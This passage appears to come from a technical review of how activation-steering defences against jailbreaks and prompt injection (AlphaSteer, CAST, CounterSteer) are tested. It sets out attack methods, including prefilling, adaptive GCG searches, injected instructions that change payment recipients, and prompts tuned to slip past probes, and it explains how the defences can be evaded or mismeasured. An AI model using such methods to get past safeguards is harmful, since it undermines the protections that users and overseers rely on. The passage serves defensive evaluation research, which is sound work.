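| Disguised harmful | (3, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1) | (2.9, 0.25) |

The method leaves the ordinary harmless prompt unchanged, whereas plain steering would have moved it to (2, 0.5). The last two rows show how the method can fail. It applies half the full correction to a harmless prompt unlike those used to find P, and only a tenth to a harmful prompt that resembles a harmless one.

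Sheng and colleagues' own experiments show the first problem. When they used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's average score on four usefulness tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9. When they kept 10% of the directions, the average attack success rate was about 18%. Keeping 99% cut it to about 1% but reduced the usefulness score to 42.1.

AlphaSteer learned its correction from activations at the last token of a prompt. In a prefilling attack, the last token before the model starts writing belongs to a partly written answer, so good results on ordinary prompts don't establish that the correction will work against prefilling.

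### The original tests

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on seven open models, using 450 harmful requests from the Sorry-Bench test set and 500 harmless instructions. They used no jailbreaks, so the test measured how well CAST made models refuse plain harmful requests. With CAST, the models refused 70% to 91% of the harmful requests and 2% to 7% of the harmless ones. On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% and of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%.

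The 450 harmful test requests were not in the training data, but the training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench requests, so the two sets may have been very similar. The scoring also favoured the defence, because a response counted as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". A response that gave criminal advice and mentioned that it was illegal would have counted as a refusal. Lee and colleagues measured usefulness only by the refusal rate on harmless prompts, not by the quality of the answers.

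Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven jailbreak attacks, including GCG, PAIR, ReNeLLM, role-play prompts and requests hidden in codes. Each attack used the same 100 AdvBench requests, and GPT-4o labelled every response as a rejection or a jailbreak. To measure usefulness, they averaged scores for general instructions, two sets of maths problems, and XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

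The success rates below are averages calculated from the paper's results for the seven attacks.

| Model | Defence | Average ASR | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.6% | 67.1 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 29.1 |
| | CAST | 16.9% | 30.2 |
| | AlphaSteer | 7.3% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 79.4% | 77.6 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 19.7 |
| | CAST | 32.7% | 30.1 |
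| | AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 75.3% | 63.8 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| | CAST | 27.0% | 25.3 |
| | AlphaSteer | 1.9% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the refusal vector alone, without the large loss of usefulness. Its weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of requests written in cipher still succeeded. The refusal vector alone made Gemma fail every maths problem, but it would appear to be the best defence if a paper reported only the attack success rate (ASR).

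### Tests by other researchers

CAST's usefulness scores in the table are low mainly because it solved none of the maths problems on any of the three models. Sheng and colleagues found that, on Llama, the similarity values for most maths problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. CAST's original test did not reveal this because its harmless prompts were general instructions.

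AlphaSteer's harmless training data included 900 maths problems, which could make its comparison with CAST unfair. Sheng and colleagues retrained AlphaSteer without those problems, and its maths scores fell by at most four points. This shows that AlphaSteer didn't need the maths data, but CAST's switch might also have worked if they had tuned it with maths problems among the harmless examples.

CAST's results also varied greatly between attacks. On Qwen2.5, a role-play prompt called AIM succeeded 75% of the time both with and without CAST, while CAST cut PAIR's success rate from 81% to 1%. The switch probably didn't turn on for most AIM prompts. An average over seven attacks depends heavily on how many of them the defence misses.

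Other papers have each tuned CAST differently, so the name refers to a somewhat different defence in each comparison. *PatchBench* (2026) chose the steering strength and the switch settings on separate validation data. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used Lee and colleagues' published code, limited the search to the first 15 layers of most models, and chose the settings that worked best on the training data.

There is less independent evidence on AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its method balanced steering and general accuracy better than AlphaSteer on three models, but its experiments concerned toxic text, not jailbreaks. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) mentions that AlphaSteer did worse than a fixed vector in a pilot on a task that involved neither toxic text nor jailbreaks. In both cases, the researchers were developing a competing method and had more reason to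 tune it than AlphaSteer.

### Baselines from the same run

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure developed CounterSteer to defend AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for the agent to follow. CounterSteer subtracts a vector from the activations of all text the agent retrieves, to make the agent less likely to treat that text as instructions. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but CounterSteer's tests are useful here because they address several weaknesses in how researchers test steering.

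The measured effect of a defence depends partly on the baseline. Russinovich ran the same undefended tests several times with greedy decoding, and the attacker's success rate ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%. A defence compared with an old baseline could appear to raise or lower the success rate by almost six points without having any effect. In his main comparison, he compared each defence with its own undefended baseline from the same run.

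Comparing a steered model only with an undefended one doesn't show whether the choice of vector matters, because any large disturbance might stop an attack. Russinovich therefore tested random vectors of the same size. In one test, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the chosen vector and 19.1% with random ones, but he used only six random vectors, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Two random vectors also reduced the agent's usefulness more than the chosen one did, which suggests that much of the loss comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

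### Harmless prompts in the attack's format

If the harmful prompts in a test use codes or role play and the harmless ones are plain questions, a defence can score well by reacting to the format. AlphaSteer's evaluation has this weakness, because its attacks included encoded text and long fictional scenarios while its harmless prompts were ordinary questions and maths problems. A defence that refused all encoded text would have blocked the encoded attacks without lowering its usefulness score. XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions test whether a defence overreacts to certain words, not whether it reacts to format.

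To check whether a defence detects harm or only the attack template, tests should also put harmless requests through the same templates, such as a recipe request encoded in the same way or placed in the same fictional scene. Prefilling tests likewise need harmless requests with prefilled openings. Otherwise, a defence that stops every prefilled response will appear to detect harm.

A benchmark's format can hide a defence's effect on performance. CounterSteer changes only the activations of retrieved text, so the model gave exactly the same answers with and without it on standard benchmarks, which contain no retrieved text. When Russinovich placed the benchmark questions inside retrieved text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and performance on an instruction-following test fell by 15.2. Scores on school maths problems didn't change.

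### Separate data for tuning and testing

Steering has many settings, including the layers, the strength and any threshold, and small changes to them can have large effects. Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the letters or words in a request. One version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a steering strength of 0.4, 51% at 0.45 and 1% at 0.5. Choosing the strength after seeing these results could make the defence look almost useless or almost perfect against this attack.

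Picking the best-scoring of many versions of a defence exaggerates its performance, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions on 50 requests each, and the true attack success rate is 20% for every version. If the results vary independently, the best version will show a rate of about 10% by luck. Its expected rate on new requests is still 20%.

Russinovich reports that one variant of CounterSteer beat the existing version in every comparison on the development data. He then ran it once on test data he had set aside, and the result reversed, so he rejected it. A single test is subject to chance, so the variant may not have been worse. But if he had reported only the development results, readers would have seen a clear improvement that the test data did not support.

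Development and test sets can be hard to keep apart. After testing, Russinovich found that 12 of the 52 examples in one test set differed from a development template only by capitalisation or a single space. He reported the overlap but left the examples in, because removing them after seeing the results would have changed the test he had planned. The defence did about equally well with and without them.

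Sheng and colleagues also separated their training and test data. They removed training prompts that closely resembled the test requests in content or intent, and none of the seven attacks appeared in the training data. They report that the training and test prompts shared few word sequences, with an average overlap score of 0.05 out of 1. This score adds little evidence of separation, because attacks that encode or rewrite a request remove most of the shared words even when the underlying request is the same.

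### Attacks that target the defence

An attack developed on an undefended model may fail against a steered one because it was not adjusted for the steering. An adaptive attack accounts for the defence, for example by running its search on the steered model.

In their main results on Llama, Sheng and colleagues found that the refusal vector alone stopped every GCG attack. They then gave GCG full access to the steered model and let it search for 200 steps. Its success rate rose from 0% to 20.5% against the refusal vector, but only from 3% to 4.5% against AlphaSteer. This counts in AlphaSteer's favour, since the same search weakened the simpler defence.

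However, the search was fairly weak. It succeeded on only 42.5% of requests against the undefended Llama, while Beyer and colleagues reached 77% on the same model with different settings. An attacker who knew AlphaSteer's formula could also look for prompts that keep the correction ΔPh small, like the disguised prompt in the example above.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes this kind of test on a different steering defence. On a small Mistral model, GCG succeeded 7.1% of the time without adapting to the defence and 12.6% when it searched against the steered model. When it also searched for prompts that would be hard for the steering to correct, the rate rose to 15.5%, more than double the non-adaptive rate, though the defence still stopped most attacks.

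One adaptive attack is not enough to test a steering-based defence. In what seemed to be Russinovich's most demanding test of CounterSteer, the attacker had the exact steering vector and optimised text against the defended model, but succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. That result alone would have made CounterSteer seem almost unbreakable, but a much simpler search, which tried 24 wordings of each injected instruction, succeeded on 13 of 18 examples. These injections changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment, and the most effective wordings sounded like routine corrections.

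He also tested CounterSteer against an automated attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure. CounterSteer reduced the attacker's success rate substantially, from 67.3% to 17.5% on one model and from 73.0% to 18.8% on another, but these rates were still well above the near-zero rates in some of his non-adaptive tests.

Test results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking *AdaSteer* (2025), another steering defence, with an attack that also steers the model's activations. An attacker with that much control could probably switch the defence off, so the result is weak evidence of how well AdaSteer would protect a hosted service whose users can only send text.

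### Incoherent output

Strong steering can turn an answer into nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. The effect on the measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge. A keyword judge counts the nonsense as a successful attack, while a language-model judge that must choose between "reject" and "jailbreak" may count it as a refusal.

Suppose a steered model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and produces gibberish for the other 40. The ASR is 40% under the keyword judge but could be 0% under the two-label judge. The 0% is correct in that nobody received harmful help, but it doesn't show that the model is damaged. If the model also produces gibberish for harmless requests, a test that only counts refusals will record those answers as normal compliance.

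GPT-4o may have labelled meaningless text as a rejection in the AlphaSteer tests. The paper prints an example in which Llama, with the refusal vector applied to every prompt, receives a request encoded as a string of letters and numbers. Its response is also encoded, and decodes to meaningless text. The paper reports that the refusal vector blocked 100% of attacks of this type, so if the printed example was part of the test, GPT-4o must have labelled the response as a rejection. The undefended model's response was also garbled, so steering didn't necessarily cause the problem.

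A judge with a third label for incoherent or irrelevant answers would separate these cases. Agnihotri and colleagues' check for repeated word sequences, which they used on quantised models, would catch some of them automatically but miss others. When Sheng and colleagues applied a rival defence, Jailbreak Antidote, to Qwen2.5 and asked for the rules of kickball, the model output database code. That code isn't repetitive, so only a check for relevance would detect the failure. Testers need to run the same checks on the undefended model, or they may blame the defence for failures that occur without it.

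*PatchBench* dealt with the problem earlier, by choosing the steering strength that produced the most refusals on the validation data without badly damaging the meaning of the responses. Russinovich added a rule that rejects any version of his defence that works by making the agent stop acting.

### Steering can weaken safety

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their style or output format, and this can make the models easier to attack. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues argued in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that activation steering compromises language models' safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites their paper and, as its title indicates, also links steering to harmful changes in behaviour.

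*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 4% of the time. A vector meant to increase self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding simple jailbreak attacks raised it to 80%.

An attacker can benefit from steering without controlling it. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the developer steered the model for a harmless purpose, such as refusing less often or producing correctly formatted data, and the attacker could only send prompts. The steering made the model more useful for ordinary tasks but also more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

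The researchers weren't trying to increase refusals with these vectors, so the results don't mean that a refusal vector will backfire. In Russinovich's tests, matched random vectors never increased the attacker's success rate. The findings still matter for products that combine several kinds of steering. A developer might test a refusal vector alone, then add a tone vector that could undo part of the protection, so the test has to cover the combination that users will receive.

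### The defenders' replies

Sheng and colleagues argue for steering mainly on practical grounds. On the same data, AlphaSteer took 90 seconds to prepare, while training Llama to refuse took 20 minutes. The trained model had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 31.4% and a usefulness score of 56.9, both clearly worse than AlphaSteer's. The comparison used one simple form of refusal training on one model, so it doesn't show that steering is better than safety training in general.

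The AlphaSteer paper acknowledges that no method is completely secure, and that AlphaSteer's effectiveness on reasoning models and on models larger than those tested is unknown.

Lee and colleagues similarly warn that CAST is very sensitive to its settings, and that an imperfect refusal vector can fail even when the switch works correctly. These problems help explain why other researchers got different results from CAST, and they mean that a published figure for CAST applies only to the settings used to produce it.

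Because some attacks still succeed, Russinovich presents CounterSteer as only one layer of protection against injected instructions. He recommends adding separate software that checks where values such as payment details came from. He also calls his strongest attacker, who knows the exact vector, a worst case. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but that doesn't give them access to a company's agent or its passwords.

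## What happened when one steering study was re-run in a newer software environment?

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested CAST and AlphaSteer against prefilling attacks, which the original tests had left out. It reported that AlphaSteer often failed to stop these attacks, despite blocking nearly every other attack on two models. However, in a correction note in the paper's second version, Mitra says that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. The note doesn't specify the errors.

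The figures are therefore not evidence that any of these defences works or fails. They are still a useful example of drift, because Mitra repeated part of the study in a newer software environment and published both sets of results.

### The tests

Mitra tested seven open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG, DeepInception, prefilling, AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic search) and intent laundering (which removes harmful-sounding words from a request but keeps its purpose). Each model faced 180 attack prompts, 20 for intent laundering and 40 for each of the other attacks. A keyword judge scored the responses. The main measure was the defence rate, the share of attack prompts that did not succeed.

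Besides CAST and AlphaSteer, the defences included a refusal vector added to every prompt, and a probe that reads the prompt and switches the refusal vector on. Mitra also designed a response probe, which reads the activations while the model writes the first five tokens of its response. If this probe detects a harmful answer, the software stops the model and returns a refusal.

### Thirteen prefilled responses

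The table shows the drift on Mistral 7B. The counts follow from the published defence rates.

| Defence | Defence rate, original | Defence rate, re-run | Successful attacks out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.472 | 85, then 95 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0.689 | 0.628 | 56, then 67 |
| CAST | 0.594 | 0.511 | 73, then 88 |
| AlphaSteer | 0.817 | 0.889 | 33, then 20 |
| Prompt probe and saved response probe | 0.706 | 0.533 | 53, then 84 |

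AlphaSteer's defence rate rose by 0.072 in the re-run, entirely because prefilling succeeded less often. Prefilling's ASR fell from 82% (33 of 40 prompts) to 50% (20 of 40). No other attack succeeded against AlphaSteer in either run, so the rise equals the 13 fewer successes divided by all 180 prompts.

The undefended model and the other defences did worse in the re-run, and AlphaSteer's advantage over no defence grew from 28.9 to 41.7 percentage points. The main table in the paper's second version compares AlphaSteer's new result with the undefended model's old one, which makes the advantage 36.1 points. Because of the same mixing, GCG appears to succeed more often with the two probes (55% of prompts) than with no defence (30%). These two figures come from different software environments, so they don't show that the probes helped the attacker.

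On Llama 3.1 8B, the newer software environment changed the conclusion as well as the attack success rates. In the original environment, prefilling succeeded on 53% of prompts with no defence and 82% with AlphaSteer, so the defence seemed to make the attack much more effective. In the newer environment, both rates were 50%, so AlphaSteer seemed to make no difference.

### A saved probe that stopped working

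The response probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. To get a score, the software multiplies each activation number by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 and −1, an activation of (3, 4) scores 2, but (3, 7) scores −1. So a saved probe's classification can change if the activations shift, even though its weights stay the same.

In the original results for Mistral, the response probe halted 82% of the prefilled attacks (33 prompts). When Mitra reloaded the saved weights, the probe halted only 12% (5 prompts). Retraining it on the original 90 examples brought the rate back to 80%.

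The retrained probe reproduced the halt rate, but it was a different detector, so the recovery is less complete than it looks. The original probe read layer 11 of the model, while the retrained one read layer 1, because the training procedure picks whichever layer best separates the training examples.

Only two of the seven models, Llama and Mistral, had this problem. Llama's saved probe halted 92% of attacks, up from 82%, and the other five models' halt rates didn't change. For those five, a probe retrained at the original layer pointed in the same direction as the saved one, with a similarity of 1.00, where 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.71 for Llama and 0.21 for Mistral.

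Rounding differences are unlikely to have changed the direction of Mistral's probe that much. A different chat template, different training examples or a mix-up between saved files could have a larger effect. Mitra doesn't report tests that would distinguish between these possibilities.

The failed probe also affected a conclusion about attacks designed to avoid detection. Mitra concluded that Mistral's probe did not fire on these attacks, but in the same experiment it did not fire on any of the 20 ordinary prefilling attacks either. The result therefore can't show that the attacker's changes made any difference.

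One of those attacks used a harmless preamble to push the harmful content past the five tokens that the probe reads. On Mistral, the saved probe halted none of the attempts, which seemed to confirm that attackers could exploit the short window. The retrained probe halted all of them, but it also halted every harmless request that used the same preamble, so it was apparently reacting to the preamble's wording.

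The main test of false alarms used 50 harmless prompts without prefilled openings, and the response probe halted none of them. But when Mitra gave harmless requests the openings used in the attacks, the retrained probe halted 92.5% of them on Mistral and 85% on Llama.

### Was the library upgrade responsible?

Mitra links the drift on Mistral to an upgrade of the Transformers library from version 5.5.4 to 5.7.0. The paper describes sensitivity to such changes as a general property of defences that act while a model runs, although Mitra acknowledges not having identified the mechanism.

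Chance alone is unlikely to explain AlphaSteer's change. The 95% intervals don't overlap: about 68% to 91% for 33 successes out of 40, and about 35% to 65% for 20 out of 40. Both runs used the same attack prompts, so a difference in prompt difficulty can't explain the change either.

The evidence that the upgrade affected the results is much weaker. One appendix lists Transformers 5.5.4 as the current environment, in which the saved probe failed. The next appendix calls 5.5.4 the original environment and 5.7.0 the current one. If both are right, the probe failed under the same version of Transformers that produced the original results, so the upgrade can't have caused the failure. If one of them is mislabelled, the upgrade could have affected both the probe and AlphaSteer, but readers can't tell from the paper which label is wrong.

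In a larger run with 200 prefilled prompts, AlphaSteer's ASR was 75% on both Mistral and Llama, which is within the interval for the original result but outside the one for the re-run. The table doesn't list the software environment for the larger run. The 75% fits the upgrade explanation if that run used the older environment. If it used the newer one, the ASR differed by 25 points between two runs in the same environment, so something else must have changed.

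The undefended results suggest that the larger run differed in something other than size. GCG succeeded on 30% of 40 prompts against undefended Mistral, but on 71.5% of 200 in the larger run. Both sets of attack strings came from the same procedure and had an average loss of 0.053, so the searches were about equally successful at making the model's target opening likely. A larger sample should make the estimate more precise, but it shouldn't more than double the rate.

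AlphaSteer's overall defence rate on Mistral was also lower in the larger run, at 0.700 instead of 0.889. Part of that fall came from a change in the mix of attacks, since prefilling supplied 40 of the 180 prompts in the smaller run and 200 of the 500 in the larger one. Even if prefilling's ASR had stayed at 50%, the overall defence rate would have fallen to 0.800.

The drift also seems too large for ordinary rounding to explain. At least 13 of AlphaSteer's 40 prefilling labels changed, or about a third, while at most 2.39% of labels changed in Kadadekar's batch-size tests. Steered responses to prefilled prompts might be unusually sensitive to rounding, but a changed default, such as the chat template, could more easily affect so many responses at once.

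The correction note makes the evaluation code another possible cause. A change to the code between runs could alter the results even if the library had no effect, and an existing error could have a different effect under a new library version. Mitra reports no experiment that changed only the Transformers version, so the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Gibberish that counted as success

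The drift may also come from counting responses that contained no harmful help as successful attacks. When Mitra combined AlphaSteer with the response probe on Mistral, the keyword judge counted three successful prefilling attacks out of 40. A language-model judge, Gemma 4 31B, rejected all three. They were incoherent text that began with the prefilled opening, which the keyword judge had counted as compliance.

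If AlphaSteer produced similar gibberish when used alone, some of the 33 original successes and the 20 in the re-run could be false positives. The fall from 82% to 50% might then reflect a change in the gibberish rather than in the amount of harmful help.

Rescoring AlphaSteer's saved responses would test this, but the published rescoring tables cover only systems that combine the response probe with another defence. In those tables, the keyword judge missed many responses that the language-model judge labelled harmful. For Llama with both probes, intent laundering succeeded on 20% of requests under the keyword judge and 70% under the language-model judge. For Mistral with both probes, DeepInception's attack success rate was 0% under the keyword judge and 40% under the language-model judge. The keyword judge's errors could therefore distort the comparison between environments in either direction.

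Another reason to suspect the scoring is that Mistral and Llama had the same prefilling ASR with AlphaSteer in every run (82%, 50% and 75%). Even if the two models were equally vulnerable, the chance of three exact matches would be about 1 in 2,000, assuming the results varied independently.

If the prefilled openings influenced the judge, they could produce such matches, because the models received the same openings. The 200-prompt run used eight openings with 25 requests each. If the judge counted every response to six openings as a success and every response to the other two as a failure, the success rate would be exactly 75%. This is only a possibility, because the paper reports results by opening for the combined system but not for AlphaSteer alone.

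### Results that don't fit together

Mitra also used 250 multiple-choice questions to check whether steering damaged Mistral's general knowledge. The model scored 51.6% with no defence and with each of the four steering methods, including the one that adds a refusal vector to every prompt. Mitra took this to mean that the benchmark can't detect the damage steering causes.

That interpretation is possible, but the scores would also be identical if the software had failed to apply the steering. In the original AlphaSteer tests, adding a refusal vector to every prompt cut Qwen2.5 7B's score on school maths problems from 96% to 1%. The two studies used different vectors, models and questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that Mitra's steering wasn't applied. Comparing the activations with and without steering would have shown directly whether it was.

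The results for Gemma 2 9B also conflict with the original study. Sheng and colleagues reported that AlphaSteer cut AutoDAN's attack success rate on this model from 95% to 2%. In Mitra's tests, AutoDAN succeeded on 65% of prompts without a defence and 75% with AlphaSteer.

The disagreement could have several causes. Mitra steered layer 14 on every model, following what the paper describes as AlphaSteer's published configuration for Mistral 7B, and didn't test whether other layers worked better. Sheng and colleagues didn't include Mistral in their main results. The studies also used different judges and may have used different AutoDAN prompts. An implementation problem is at least as plausible as a failed replication of AlphaSteer, which is how a reader might have treated the result without the correction note.

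### Does the theory survive?

The correction concerns the paper's empirical results, not its central theoretical claim, which is a logical argument that coding errors can't refute. The claim is that if a defence decides whether to act by comparing an activation at one layer with a harmless reference, it can't stop an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer.

It is almost true by definition that a gate that acts only on harmful-looking inputs won't act on a harmless-looking one. This is informative about prefilling only if prefilled prompts produce harmless-looking activations. That is an empirical question, and the evidence that they do comes from the same study.

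Mitra examined 1,000 pairs of requests and prefills on each of two models. For AlphaSteer, a smaller Ph generally means a weaker correction. On Llama, prefilling reduced the size of Ph in 89.5% of pairs, which Mitra describes as the correction collapsing towards zero. But the average reduction was only 0.30 from a starting value of 7.42, or about 4%, so most of the correction should have remained.

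On Mistral, prefilling increased the size of Ph in 92.1% of pairs. AlphaSteer would then tend to apply a larger correction, the opposite of what would happen if it treated the prompt as harmless. Mitra suggests that the correction pointed in the wrong direction, but didn't test this. Even if that explanation is right, the theoretical claim doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to defences that fail to act.

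CAST is not a better example either. In Mitra's version, CAST steers when an activation's similarity to a harmless reference falls below 0.3. Prefilling lowered the average similarity to typical harmless prompts from 0.80 to 0.24 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.29 on Llama. If CAST used a similar reference, prefilling would usually have switched the steering on.

A simpler explanation for these failures is that the steering was too weak. When the refusal vector is added to every prompt, no gate has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Yet in the original run, prefilling succeeded against this method on 53% of prompts on Mistral and 75% on Llama. Even a perfect gate wouldn't help much if the vector it applies can't change the answer. The evaluation errors may affect these figures too, so the figures don't establish that weak steering was the cause, but they show that the theory isn't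 needed to explain the reported results.

Mitra presents the response probe as the solution that follows from the theory. But this probe also reads activations at one layer, and the theory explicitly covers gates that check every generated token. An attacker who found a prefill that the probe classified as harmless could get past it for the same reason. Mitra searched for such prefills on Llama, and the probe halted 65% of the attacks that used them, compared with 80% of those that used ordinary prefills. With only 20 attacks in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

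## How can a real change in robustness be told from a change in measurement?

Mitra's steering study left several explanations open because no experiment changed only one part of the evaluation setup. A researcher who still has the old system and its saved responses can usually narrow down why an attack success rate (ASR) changed by working through six steps:

1. Re-run the undefended model with the old settings in the current software environment.
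2. Rescore the saved responses with the new judge.
3. Change the remaining components one at a time.
4. Have people label a sample of the responses that the judge flagged and a sample of those that it didn't.
5. Repeat complete runs, including the attack's search.
6. Attribute the difference to its causes, with a margin of error for each.

### Re-running the baseline

As in Mitra's study, an old undefended rate may no longer hold in a new environment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's answers to questions about its own behaviour and to plain harmful requests. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session as a control, and its results differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers.

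If the re-run baseline matches the saved one, the software environment probably didn't cause the change. If it doesn't, the researcher should compare the defence with the new baseline and look for changed defaults, such as the chat template.

The baseline should also get as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks in that benchmark had scored 88% on this model. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but repetition alone came close to the best attack.

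A high baseline can also mean that the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the benchmark's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

### A fall from 60% to 35%

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 requests, with one response to each, and measures an ASR of 60%. A year later, the developer tests the model's successor on the same requests and measures 35%. The judge and the chat template have also changed. The re-run baseline still gives 60%, so the developer changes the three components in turn:

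| Setup | ASR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge, old template, old model | 60% | |
| New judge on the same responses | 45% | −15 |
| New template as well | 40% | −5 |
| New model as well | 35% | −5 |

The judge accounts for 15 points of the 25-point fall. This part is evaluation drift, because the responses were identical. The template accounts for another 5 points, which reflect better protection for users if the developer's product now uses the new template. If the testers merely corrected a formatting mistake, the product is as safe as before. Only the last 5 points suggest that the new model is more robust than the old one.

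Rescoring isolates the judge's effect only if the old judge did not influence which responses were generated. Some attacks use a judge to guide their search or decide when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a judge affects the responses that any later judge scores. To measure the full effect of changing judges, the developer would have to rerun the attack with the new judge guiding it.

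The developer also has to choose between resending the old attack prompts to the new model, which tests whether those prompts still work, and using the same attack method to search for new ones, which tests whether the method still works.

### Why the order of changes matters

The developer could have changed the model first. A crossed design, which tests every combination of old and new components, shows what would have happened. Suppose it gives these rates:

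| Template and model | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old template, old model | 60% | 45% |
| New template, old model | 56% | 40% |
| Old template, new model | 42% | 38% |
| New template, new model | 40% | 35% |

When the model changes first, the ASR falls from 60% to 42%. The new template then lowers it to 40%, and the new judge lowers it to 35%. The total drop is still 25 points, but the model now accounts for 18 of them instead of 5.

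The shares differ because the effect of one component depends on another. The new model's improvement is 16 to 18 points under the old judge but only 5 to 7 under the new one. This could happen if the old model often rambled without helping, the old judge counted the rambling as a successful jailbreak, and the new model refuses instead. Averaging over all six orders gives 10 points for the judge, 3.5 for the template and 11.5 for the model. But 11.5 points doesn't match the model's improvement under either judge, so finding out which judge is right is more useful than averaging.

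Kaplan's study found a large interaction of this kind between training and reasoning mode. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. One set of questions tested whether the model would turn down extra resources or power. With reasoning switched on, the harmful training lowered the share of good answers by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. With reasoning off, it lowered the share by 30.4 points. A researcher who tested only one setting could have concluded that the training had almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the setting.

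The eight rates in the invented example require only four sets of responses, because both judges can score each set. But the number of combinations doubles with every added component, so ten components would need 1,024. Beyer and colleagues needed fewer runs in their tests of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B because they started from one reference setup, with an ASR of 77%, and changed individual settings. Storing the weights in 8 bits gave 71%, and allowing unusual characters in the attack text gave 73%. This design can show which settings deserve attention, but not whether their effects add up when several change together. A crossed design is most useful for the two or three components that seem to matter most.

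### Checking the judge against people

In the invented example, people could label all 100 responses from each model under the new template. Suppose they find 41 successes for the old model and 36 for the new one. The new judge's figures were 40% and 35%, while the old judge's were 56% and 40%. The old judge therefore overstated the old model's vulnerability, and the best estimate of the model's improvement is about 5 points. The developer should also compare individual labels because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, a judge's total can match the human total even when their labels differ on which responses succeeded.

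Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. For larger tests, Nguyen and colleagues advise labelling both the responses on which judges disagree and a representative sample of the whole set. The disagreements show why changing the judge changed the rate, and the sample can reveal mistakes the judges share.

People need to label responses from both systems, because a defence can change the style of a model's answers and therefore the judge's errors. Kaplan correctly argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where they differ. Two systems each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts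 more failures as successes on the second.

Beyer and colleagues found a published comparison whose conclusion changed when human labels replaced an automated judge's. An OpenAI study had compared o1, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally robust, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Under human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5.

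Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the automated judge's counts from a chart, and they treated the two models' results as if they came from separate sets of requests. They could have used a more sensitive test if they had known the outcome for each request.

### How large is the margin of error?

If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, the ASR is 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary between samples:

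standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of requests)

The standard error here is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 36% to 64%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 37% to 63%.

This interval assumes that the 50 requests are a random sample from a larger population and are independent of each other. Reworded versions of one request are not independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Kaplan dealt with this problem by counting each question as one unit, however many paraphrases it had.

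When both setups use the same requests, researchers can compare them request by request. Suppose rescoring in the invented example changed these labels:

| | New judge: success | New judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge: success | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Old judge: failure | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Twenty labels changed from success to failure and five from failure to success, for a net fall of 15 points. McNemar's test uses only these 25 changed labels. If neither judge tended to give more successes than the other, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

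(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 225 / 25 = 9

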